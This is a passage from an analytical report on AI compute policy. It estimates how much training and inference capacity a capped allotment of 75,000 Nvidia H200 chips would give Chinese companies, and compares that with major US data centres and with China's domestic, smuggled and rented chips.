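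The real figure could be much lower, because a developer with a million chips rarely wants to use most of them on one model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimated that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs (AI chips). He said it "would be pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up about half of its chips for three months, since it also needs them to serve users and run experiments. At 35% utilisation, 75,000 H200s would take about 15 months to do 10²⁷ FLOP.

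US developers can also train more models at a time. According to Lee (2025), the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. The 75,000 H200s could complete about three a month.

### What the formula leaves out

#### Experiments

The formula covers only the run that produces the finished model. Before that run, developers test designs on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours for V3 exclude all of this earlier work.

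Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. If a company with 75,000 H200s and no other research chips divided the chips' time in the same proportions, it would have the equivalent of 35 to 82 days of the full cluster each year for all of its final runs, which is less than a single 90-day run on the full cluster would need.

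Companies that follow the leaders may need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published work or stronger models' outputs. MiniMax's higher share supports this, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A company with other chips could also use those for experiments and save its H200s for the final training run. The large Chinese companies would have good reason to do that, since Beijing's permission to buy H200s was for training.

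#### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, one token at a time, takes much of the time. As with any inference, the chips spend much of that time reading parameters from memory, so their utilisation is low. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

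If a company spent the last 30 of its 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, its total training compute would fall from 2.0×10²⁶ to about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP. The model would not necessarily be worse, but comparing models by FLOP becomes less informative as developers spend more of their training time on reinforcement learning.

This stage can involve a lot of work. For Kimi K3, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine versions of the model, covering three subject areas at three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to combine their skills. Codepointer reports that training and evaluation used more than 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where the model can run commands. A sandbox could spend about 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model to generate text.

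#### Failures

During pre-training, the chips work through a batch of text together and combine their results before starting the next batch. If one chip fails, the others usually have to stop, and the job restarts from the last saved copy of the model.

Suppose each chip, along with the equipment connected to it, fails once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would then have a failure about once a day. A cluster of 75,000 chips would have one every 40 minutes. If each failure set training back ten minutes, the company would lose a quarter of its training time. It would need to save its progress often and have spare servers ready to take over.

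Training can also go wrong even when the hardware works. Sometimes the model's errors suddenly increase, and developers have to return to an earlier copy and repeat days of work. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this with V3, so its chip-hour total comes from an unusually smooth run.

#### Networking

Larger clusters are also harder to keep busy. SK Telecom's early results were weak largely because its engineers had divided parts of the model among groups of 32 chips, which meant sending a lot of data over the network between servers. Groups of eight worked much better, and eight H200s fit in one server.

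A cluster of 75,000 chips would be 49 times as large as SK Telecom's, but its batches could not grow in proportion. Very large batches waste computing power, because the developer adjusts the parameters fewer times for the same amount of text. SK Telecom used a published formula to choose its batch size and then rounded up, eventually to about 75 million tokens. For a run of 2×10²⁶ FLOP, the same formula gives about 270 million tokens. That is about 3,500 tokens per chip, compared with 49,000 in SK Telecom's run.

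At 35% utilisation, the cluster would finish a batch about every 14 seconds when training the enlarged version of V4-Pro described above. SK Telecom's cluster took about 32 seconds per batch at its best test speed. The chips would therefore have to combine their results more than twice as often, and for a model several times as large. If the network were too slow for this, utilisation would fall below 35%, and buying more chips would make the problem worse.

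## How much AI use could 75,000 H200s serve?

A fleet of 75,000 H200s could process about 6 trillion tokens a day if it ran a large Chinese model at a comfortable speed for users. That is about 4% of the 180 trillion a day that ByteDance reported for its Doubao models in June 2026. The share could reach 18% if ByteDance's service were as efficient as DeepSeek's was in early 2025.

### Reading and writing

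A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes all of the prompt's tokens together. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so the main limit is arithmetic speed. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth becomes the main limit. Verda, which rents out AI chips, therefore expected the H200 to start an answer no sooner than the H100 but to generate the rest of it faster.

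DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, takes much longer to write an answer than to read a prompt. It is the same size as V3, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Reading an 8,000-token prompt takes about 6×10¹⁴ operations, which an eight-chip H200 server could do in less than a tenth of a second at half its FP8 peak. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes an eighth as much arithmetic, but it takes 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

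Servers make up for this by writing answers for many users at once, if all the conversations fit in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 of the 1,128 gigabytes on a server with eight H200s, leaving 128 gigabytes for conversations. R1 leaves 457 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is too little for R1, so an operator has to spread the model over at least two servers.

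The extra memory makes the H200 much faster than the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports a top speed of 2,965 tokens per second per chip, compared with 1,376 in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*.

### Tokens per day

The number of tokens a company can process is:

tokens per day = number of servers × tokens per second per server × 86,400

A day has 86,400 seconds, and 75,000 chips make 9,375 servers of eight chips each. If each server generated 10,000 tokens a second, for example, together they would generate about 8 trillion tokens a day.

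In SemiAnalysis' tests, R1 read about 8,000 tokens and wrote about 1,000 for each request. When every user received 50 tokens a second, each H200 processed 982 tokens a second. A server processed about 7,900 a second, including about 870 that it wrote. At that rate, 75,000 chips could handle about 700 million such requests a day.

The table shows how the total changes with the speed that each user gets.

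| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per day on 75,000 chips (trillion) | Of which written (trillion) | Answers in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,388 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 390,000 |
| 50 | 982 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 160,000 |
| 75 | 647 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 249 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 20,000 |

Even at 50 tokens a second, the chips use less than 4% of their peak FP8 arithmetic, compared with the 17% DeepSeek averaged when training V3. Operators can process more tokens in total by serving each user more slowly. At SemiAnalysis' highest total throughput, 75,000 chips would process 19 trillion tokens a day, including about 2 trillion that they generate, but each user would get fewer than 30 tokens a second.

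#### What DeepSeek achieved

DeepSeek's own service did much better than these tests. The company disclosed that over 24 hours in late February 2025, an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s, read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, or about 8,600 written tokens per second per server. At the same rate, 9,375 servers would read 25 trillion tokens a day and write 7 trillion, a total of 32 trillion.

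Most of the difference comes from the requests. Many prompts begin with text the system has already processed, such as standard instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. If the operator saved the results in a cache, the chips can skip that part. DeepSeek's cache covered 56% of the tokens read, so its servers had to process only 1.6 new prompt tokens for each token they wrote, compared with eight in SemiAnalysis' test. DeepSeek's users also got only 20 to 22 tokens a second, and the company spread each copy of the model over many servers, which left more memory for conversations.

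ByteDance's traffic is probably closer to DeepSeek's than to the test. At 982 tokens a second per chip, serving 180 trillion tokens a day would take 2.1 million H200s, more than twice the US ceiling for all of China. ByteDance is unlikely to have that much computing power for inference, so its average token probably takes less computation than that rate implies. Some of its models may also be smaller than R1.

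### Newer models are harder to serve

Chinese developers' largest models are now bigger than R1, which is nearly two years old. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it fits on one H200 server only if engineers store them at an average of less than 6 bits each. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, the model ran at 311 to 370 tokens per second per chip with prompts and answers of equal length. At that rate, 75,000 chips would process 2.0 to 2.4 trillion tokens a day, half of them in answers.

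Nvidia's benchmark data from May 2026 show 1,053 to 1,319 tokens per second per chip for the same model, or 7 to 9 trillion a day for 75,000 chips. But these figures include input tokens, which outnumbered output tokens eight to one, and users got only about 8 tokens a second or less. Either way, the chips would generate roughly a trillion output tokens a day.

With either of two other Chinese models, 75,000 H200s could serve about 6 trillion total tokens a day. SemiAnalysis measured 974 tokens per second per chip for recent versions of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, at 30 tokens a second for each user. Z.ai's GLM-5 reached at most 852 tokens per second per chip in SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*.

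The newest flagship models do not fit on one server. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that hosts the model, so it needs two servers. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters (程, 2026, *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*) and would need three servers at 8 bits per parameter.

In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, H200s running K3 produced 70 tokens a second per chip when each user received 107 tokens a second. GB300s, which are B300s in racks of 72 closely linked chips, produced 11,814 per chip. At those rates, about 450 GB300s could match the output of all 75,000 H200s. The gap would probably be smaller at lower speeds per user, since 107 tokens a second is demanding for an H200 even with a smaller model. Still, a company with only H200s would have good reason to serve most of its customers with a smaller model than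 K3.

AMD's chips would add less than their specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis tested the MI300X, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the MI325X but less memory. When running V4-Pro, the MI300X processed 71% as many tokens as an H200 if each user got 13 tokens a second, but 26% as many if each user got 26 tokens a second. The MI325X should do better, but ByteDance and Tencent could not count on their AMD allotments to double the number of users they could serve.

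### Comparison with demand

ByteDance's figure of 180 trillion tokens a day comes from Tan Dai, the president of its cloud business, Volcano Engine. *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), an article from the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, reports that he saw no sign of growth slowing. The figure had risen by 60 trillion in three months, from 120 trillion in March. At that rate, 6.4 trillion tokens a day of new capacity would have covered about ten days of growth. If use kept growing by half every three months, it would reach about 400 trillion tokens a day in December, and the share that 75,000 H200s could serve would fall by more than half.

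The total combines tokens read and written. With the same mix as SemiAnalysis' test, Doubao would write about 20 trillion tokens a day, and 75,000 H200s could write 0.7 trillion. With DeepSeek's mix, Doubao would write 39 trillion and the chips could write 7 trillion.

These different kinds of token also take different amounts of computing. ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro to read new text, 1.2 yuan for text in its cache and 30 yuan for text the model writes. If prices roughly follow costs, a written token takes 25 times as much computing as a cached one.

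Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, probably increase the share of cached tokens because, as TechNode notes, they repeatedly read context and call tools. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that Tan attributed the recent growth mainly to video creation and agents. Video complicates the comparison further because a text model's speed is a poor guide to how many video tokens a chip can generate.

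#### Alibaba and the rest of China

Alibaba told investors in March that token use on its Model Studio platform had grown sixfold in three months, according to Moomoo's *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. It has not disclosed a daily total.

Lizzie Li, an analyst at IDC, reported a forecast that Chinese companies would use about 40,000 trillion tokens on cloud models in 2026, or 110 trillion a day. Alibaba's share was 27% in the first half of 2025, according to Yicai Global (2025). If it kept that share, it would handle roughly 30 trillion tokens a day in 2026.

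An allotment of 75,000 H200s could serve about a fifth of that at SemiAnalysis' speed, or all of it at DeepSeek's. But the 27% figure is old, and IDC's figures mainly cover business customers on public clouds, according to KrASIA's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. Alibaba also needs computing power for its own consumer apps.

TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts China's total use at more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June. One allotment would cover between 1% and 6% of that. The national figure is harder to trust than ByteDance's. It was 140 trillion in March, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). Subtracting Doubao's use leaves 20 trillion for everyone else in March and 320 trillion in June, a 16-fold increase in three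 months. Some of that growth may be real, since Alibaba Cloud's revenue from selling tokens rose 15-fold in the first five months of the year, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lifts MaaS revenue with deeper focus on AI coding*. But the government may also have started counting more kinds of use.

These shares assume a full allotment of 75,000 chips. By August, ByteDance had received roughly 10,000 H200s on the mainland. At SemiAnalysis' speed, those chips could process about 0.8 trillion tokens a day, or 0.5% of Doubao's traffic.

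### Serving or training

A company can use its chips to train models, run its own products or serve cloud customers, and a shortage forces it to choose. Hawkins and King reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2025 that when chips are scarce, "we prioritise internal use instead of renting it out externally". He added that Tencent's cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips. Internal use includes both training and running Tencent's own products, so we can't tell from his statement which of those Tencent puts first.

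A year later, the shortage was affecting training too. After Washington restricted remote access to Nvidia chips in November 2026, Lau said that Tencent would probably have to change the training schedule for its next models, according to Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

For ByteDance, training looks like the better use of H200s. If it used all 75,000 for a 90-day training run instead of serving users, it would give up about 570 trillion tokens at SemiAnalysis' speed, or three days of Doubao's June traffic. At DeepSeek's speed, it would give up 16 days. The run could train a model with about twenty times the compute of V4-Pro. Beijing's preference for domestic chips in inference is another reason to use H200s for training.

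The choice is harder for Alibaba, because the same chips could serve a much larger share of its cloud traffic. It also sells computing time to other developers, including Moonshot, so competitors train their models on some of its chips.

Companies can avoid part of the trade-off by switching chips between jobs. DeepSeek moved servers from its public service to research and training at night, when fewer people used the service. This works well for small experiments and for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, but less well for a pre-training run that needs tens of thousands of chips continuously for months.

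A very large model also takes more computing power to serve. The enlarged version of V4-Pro that 75,000 H200s could train in 90 days would have 220 billion active parameters, about six times as many as R1. If its total parameters grew in proportion, each copy would need four H200 servers even at 4 bits per parameter. If its speed fell in proportion to the increase in active parameters, all 75,000 chips could process only about 1 trillion tokens a day, or 0.6% of Doubao's traffic in June. ByteDance would probably have to reserve such a model for its highest-paying customers or use it to train smaller models.

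## How does a 75,000-chip cluster compare with the largest US clusters?

A cluster of 75,000 H200s would have about 5% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre in late 2026. It would also be smaller than Colossus 1, an older site in the same city that reached 100,000 Nvidia H100s in September 2024.

### Power

NVIDIA's *DGX H200* lists a maximum power use of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H200s. At that rate, 75,000 chips would use up to 96 megawatts, close to Bloomberg's estimate of roughly 100.

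A data centre also needs power for cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally assumes that cooling and other overhead add 20% to peak demand at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 40% elsewhere. That would bring the site's peak demand to between 115 and 134 megawatts. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of the maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, or about 70 to 107 megawatts here. Bloomberg's figure is reasonable for the servers at full power or for the whole site on a busy day, but the company would need a larger grid connection.

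Megawatts are a poor guide to a data centre's computing power, though they are a popular way to compare data centres, partly because outsiders can estimate them from satellite images of cooling equipment. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A server with eight B200s, the Blackwell chip that came before the B300, draws up to 14.3 kilowatts and peaks at 36,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, according to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2024). An H200 server peaks at about 16,000 trillion. The newer server does 2.3 times as much arithmetic with 1.4 times as much power. If a company filled the same 96 megawatts with B200 servers, it would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents instead of 75,000.

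Chinese chips are at the other end of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, slightly more than a full allotment of H200s would provide, but that its computing equipment needs 170 megawatts.

### What US companies run now

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known US sites at the end of November 2026, plus a large Google site. It counts only chips that Epoch AI believes are running, and the megawatts exclude cooling. The last column gives the computing power of 75,000 H200s as a share of each site's.

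| Site | Owner of the chips (users) | Chips | H100-equivalents | Megawatts | Reached this size | 75,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor) | about 580,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | by November 2026 | 5% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (OpenAI) | about 400,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | 1,019,000 | 824 | November 2026 | 7% |
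| New Carlisle | Amazon (Anthropic) | more than 1 million Amazon Trainium2s | 818,000 | 1,037 | October 2026 | 9% |
| Prometheus | Meta (Meta) | about 305,000 Nvidia B300s | 770,000 | 676 | November 2026 | 10% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft (probably OpenAI and Microsoft) | about 305,000 Nvidia B200s | 769,000 | 636 | June 2026 | 10% |
| Pryor | Google (possibly Google DeepMind) | Google TPUs | 637,000 | 368 | September 2026 | 12% |

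SpaceXAI is the successor to xAI, the developer of Grok. Trainium2 is Amazon's own AI chip, and TPUs are Google's. Most of the chip counts are rough estimates, made by dividing a site's computing power by that of one chip. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

New Carlisle has more than twice as many chips as Abilene and draws more electricity, but it has about 20% less computing power because it uses a weaker chip.

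Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same margin applies to computing power, 75,000 H200s would have between 3.6% and 7.1% as much as Colossus 2. The quality of the evidence also varies by site.

- **Abilene.** Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The date for the last two is an estimate based on how long earlier buildings took. Without them, the capped cluster would be 10% of the site instead of 7%.
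- **Prometheus.** Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents. In late August, infrared video from a drone showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) put the site at 536,000 H100-equivalents at that point. The higher figure in the table assumes that two gas power plants were fully running by the end of November. If they were not, the capped cluster could be as much as 14% of the site.
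- **Pryor.** Drone images from September showed the cooling fans of the second building spinning, so it was probably in use. Its computing power is less certain. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* (2026) lists only older TPUs, but its figures imply that the second building gets about four times as much computing power from each megawatt as the first. Either the building has newer chips or the estimate is too high.

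The cap applies to all the H200s a company can get under licence, while each row of the table is a single site, and US companies usually have several. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and part of the Colossus sites. It also uses 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips at Lake Mariner, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Lake Mariner is too small for the table, but its 293,000 H100-equivalents are about four times the computing power of 75,000 H200s.

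### Sites and clusters

A data centre is not necessarily one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and have the same hardware owner or operator, even if they do not share a network. A large site may also run many jobs at once for different customers.

SpaceX's stock-market prospectus describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, a second of the same size, and a later expansion of at least 220,000 more, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Each of the first two clusters has about 278,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 75,000 H200s would have 27% of the computing power of either one, compared with 5% for the whole site.

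SpaceX also rents out some of the capacity. It says in its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing power at Colossus and Colossus 2. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the time, so no single developer had the whole site.

Some companies are instead combining sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centres, meant to let sites in different states train a model together. The Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and 75,000 H200s would be 6% of that.

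At equal utilisation, a training run that takes 90 days on 75,000 H200s would take about 24 days on one of the 110,000-chip clusters at Colossus 2 and less than five days on the whole site. The five-day figure is optimistic because utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow.

### When US companies passed this size

Colossus 1 was the first US site with more than 75,000 Hopper chips. According to Epoch AI, it had about 25,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 100,000 by 2 September. Google had reached 80,000 H100-equivalents at its Papillion site a few weeks earlier.

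Colossus 1 doubled to 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025. New Carlisle took the record for size with 300,000 that June, and several sites have held it since. The record has doubled every seven months on average. The latest figure for Colossus 2 fits that trend, since it is nearly 15 times that of Colossus 1 in September 2024, or almost four doublings in 27 months.

A Chinese company that switched on 75,000 H200s in December 2026 would therefore be more than two years behind the US companies on this measure. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland by August, which would be a tenth of Colossus 1 at its 2024 size and 0.7% of Colossus 2.

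The fixed cap has also become tighter relative to the largest US clusters. When Bloomberg reported the proposal in March 2026, the largest US site was New Carlisle, with about 471,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). A cluster of 75,000 H200s would have had 16% of that site's computing power. Nine months later, the same cluster would have had 5% of the largest site's. If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months, the share would fall below 3% by the summer of 2027.

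Better chips account for part of this growth. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. US companies can get more computing power from the same electricity by buying newer chips. A company limited to H200s would need about twice as much electricity to double its computing power, even if the US government let it buy the extra chips.

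### What US companies plan to run

Several US sites are due to grow well beyond Colossus 2's current size. The next table gives Epoch AI's projections.

| Site | H100-equivalents running | H100-equivalents planned | Expected date | 75,000 H200s as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion | 0 | 5,240,000 | late 2029 | 1.4% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 446,000 | 4,528,000 | spring 2028 | 1.7% |
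| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,824,000 | early 2027 | 4.1% |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,746,000 | early 2028 | 4.3% |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 1,164,000 | summer 2028 | 6.4% |

The Wisconsin site is the clearest case of computing power growing faster than electricity use. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects that the site's electrical power will rise about sixfold and its computing power about tenfold. The nine buildings planned for 2028 would provide roughly 2,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about three times as many as H200 servers do.

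These plans are much less certain than the figures for running sites. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but it had only about half that at the end of August. The June projection for Hyperion was 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) now gives 5.2 million in late 2029. In August, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2's next expansion in February 2027, but by November the site had already grown by a third.

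SpaceX's own targets are much higher. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that the company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in mid-2026 and expected more than two by the end of the year. Musk gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 and said the company would probably get close to 15 even with delays. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports a lower figure from the same call, closer to ten gigawatts of capacity than five. The higher figures may refer to available power and cooling, while the lower one may refer to installed chips.

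Even five gigawatts would be about 50 times the power of the capped cluster. But SpaceX would have to more than double its capacity in a year to reach that, and grow it at least fivefold to reach the larger targets. Epoch AI projects only 1.5 gigawatts for Colossus 2, by far the company's largest site.

### Capital spending

US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the earlier 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. With annual GDP of roughly $31 trillion, that is about $110 billion in three months. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep spending at that rate. Hawkins and King reported in March that the largest US data-centre operators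 planned to spend far more than their Chinese competitors.

Epoch AI's cost estimates for late 2026 are $39.3 billion for New Carlisle and $31.2 billion for Abilene, compared with $6.4 billion for Huawei's Horinger site and $4.5 billion for another Chinese site, Envision Galaxy in Ulanqab. All four work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt, so the differences in estimated cost mostly reflect differences in power. The estimates probably don't capture differences in what companies pay for chips, buildings and labour.

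At the same rate, a data centre for 75,000 H200s would cost about $3.6 billion. This total is plausible, since the chips alone would cost about $2 billion at $27,000 each. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs about $3.6 billion every three months.

Large Chinese companies appear willing to spend far more than the cap allows. The 948,950 chips in Alibaba's applications would cost about $26 billion at the same price, excluding servers and buildings. If they were all H200s, they would provide about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2. Some of the applications may be duplicates, so Alibaba may never have planned to spend that much. But it had told Nvidia it wanted more than 150,000 H200s, which would have cost over $4 billion, more than twice the price of the 75,000 chips that BIS approved.

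## What other computing power can Chinese companies use?

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Chinese companies could use AI computing power equal to about 4.6 million H100s in October 2026 (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). A full allotment of 75,000 H200s would be 1.6% of that total. The total includes chips that companies already own, domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips they rent in other countries, none of which the cap limits.

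The table compares the main sources with the cap, using estimates from the institute and from Erich Grunewald, who researches China's supply of AI chips. Amounts are in B300-equivalents, each worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Source | B300-equivalents | Number of 75,000-chip H200 allotments |
|---|---|---|
| One full allotment of H200s | 30,000 | 1 |
| All 879,868 chips licensed by May 2026 | 390,000 | 13 |
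| H200s on the mainland by November 2026 | 12,000–24,000 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | 2–5 |
| Chips smuggled or illegally made abroad in 2026 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| ByteDance's largest cluster rented from Oracle | 250,000 | 8 |
| All remote access in 2026 | 400,000 | 13 |

Chinese companies got about as much computing power from rented chips as they would have from all the chips BIS had licensed by May, if those chips had arrived.

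### Chips that companies already own

Rented chips make up about 1 million of the institute's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The other 3.6 million would come from chips that Chinese companies own. Some are Nvidia chips that they bought legally before the US tightened its rules, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. Others are H20s, which are so much slower at arithmetic that it would take about 500,000 of them to match 75,000 H200s.

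The 3.6 million figure looks high next to other estimates. Grunewald forecast that Chinese companies would acquire the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s in 2026, including legal H200s, most of which did not arrive. Even if the companies acquired all 800,000, they would need to have already owned 2.8 million H100-equivalents to reach 3.6 million, although the US had barred them from buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022. The institute may be counting more smuggled chips than Grunewald does, or converting Chinese chips into H100-equivalents more generously. If the true total was half as large, an allotment of 75,000 H200s would add about 3% to it.

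### Chips made in China

The Institute for Progress expected Huawei, the telecoms company that makes Ascend AI chips, to produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, according to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. That would be between 0.9% and 2.3% of the 6.89 million expected for the United States. The US figure presumably counts chips that American companies design, since Taiwan manufactures most of them. This report has no published 2026 range for any other Chinese chipmaker.

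One allotment of 75,000 H200s has between a fifth and a half of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. The 879,868 licensed chips come to about 390,000 B300-equivalents, assuming all the Nvidia chips were H200s and all the AMD chips were MI325Xs. That is between 2.4 and 6.3 times Huawei's output, but only 5.7% of the American total.

Epoch AI separately estimated the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips at less than 4% of what Nvidia shipped worldwide, according to ServerNews. For Huawei to reach the top of the institute's range and stay under 4%, Nvidia would have to ship more than 4 million B300-equivalents, or about 58% of the institute's US total. Nvidia is by far the largest American supplier, so the two estimates are compatible.

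Huawei claimed in February that its Ascend chips had begun outselling Nvidia's in China. That could be true even with Ascend output so low, because Nvidia was selling so little there.

#### How good the chips are

Individual Chinese chips are also weaker. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on the market for three months when he wrote, still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so it also beats the 950PR.

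Huawei can make up for some of this by linking more chips together. The company says it has put more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems into operation. It has also moved up the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. Larger systems need more electricity, but the Chinese government may well accept that. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, an industry guide from the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that China will accept higher power use and weaker chips in exchange for more control over its supply.

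Alibaba designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to Chan. The company is already using its own chips to train the next version of Qwen, its main family of models, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

Accounts of Wu's November earnings call differ on how ready these chips are. Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026) quotes him saying they can "already" support training the very largest models. Yicai Global reports that he expects them to fully support such training by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba also has to make enough of them. Wu expects production to increase substantially in 2027 or 2028, and he expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after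 2027.

The institute's range for Huawei leaves out T-Head and other chip designers such as Beijing-based Cambricon, so it understates China's total output. But these companies all need the same scarce type of memory.

#### Why memory limits production

AI chips store a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor in the same package. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking thin memory chips and running thousands of vertical connections through them. The connections let the processor read data much faster than it could from ordinary memory. This speed matters most for inference.

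High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because a defect in one layer can ruin the whole stack. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of it, and US rules restrict its sale to China. Chinese chipmakers therefore depend on stockpiles, smuggling and domestic manufacturers that are still learning to make it.

Grunewald thought that China was probably making fairly large numbers of processors but lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them all into finished chips. For example, if Huawei had a million processors but only enough HBM for 400,000, it could finish only 400,000 chips. Epoch AI also considers the HBM shortage the main obstacle to higher Chinese output. Grunewald expected production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, produced more HBM.

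The computing power available to Chinese companies will depend heavily on how quickly Chinese chip production grows. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, includes a scenario in which the United States strictly enforces its controls on chips and remote access. In that scenario, the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 would be 17 times what Chinese companies could use if Chinese chip production grew slowly, and 5 times if it grew quickly.

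### Smuggled chips

Grunewald attributed the remaining 15% or so of his forecast, about 48,000 B300-equivalents, to smuggled chips and to Ascend chips that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei through front companies. That is 1.6 times one company's full allotment of H200s. It is the least certain part of his forecast because there are no published sales figures for smuggled chips.

Smugglers had presumably brought in at least some of the banned Blackwell servers on sale in China in October. But H200 server prices tripled, which suggests that smuggling fell far short of demand.

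Some cases combine smuggling with remote access. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group. Exporters generally need a licence to sell controlled American technology to anyone on that list.

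### How many chips China acquired in 2026

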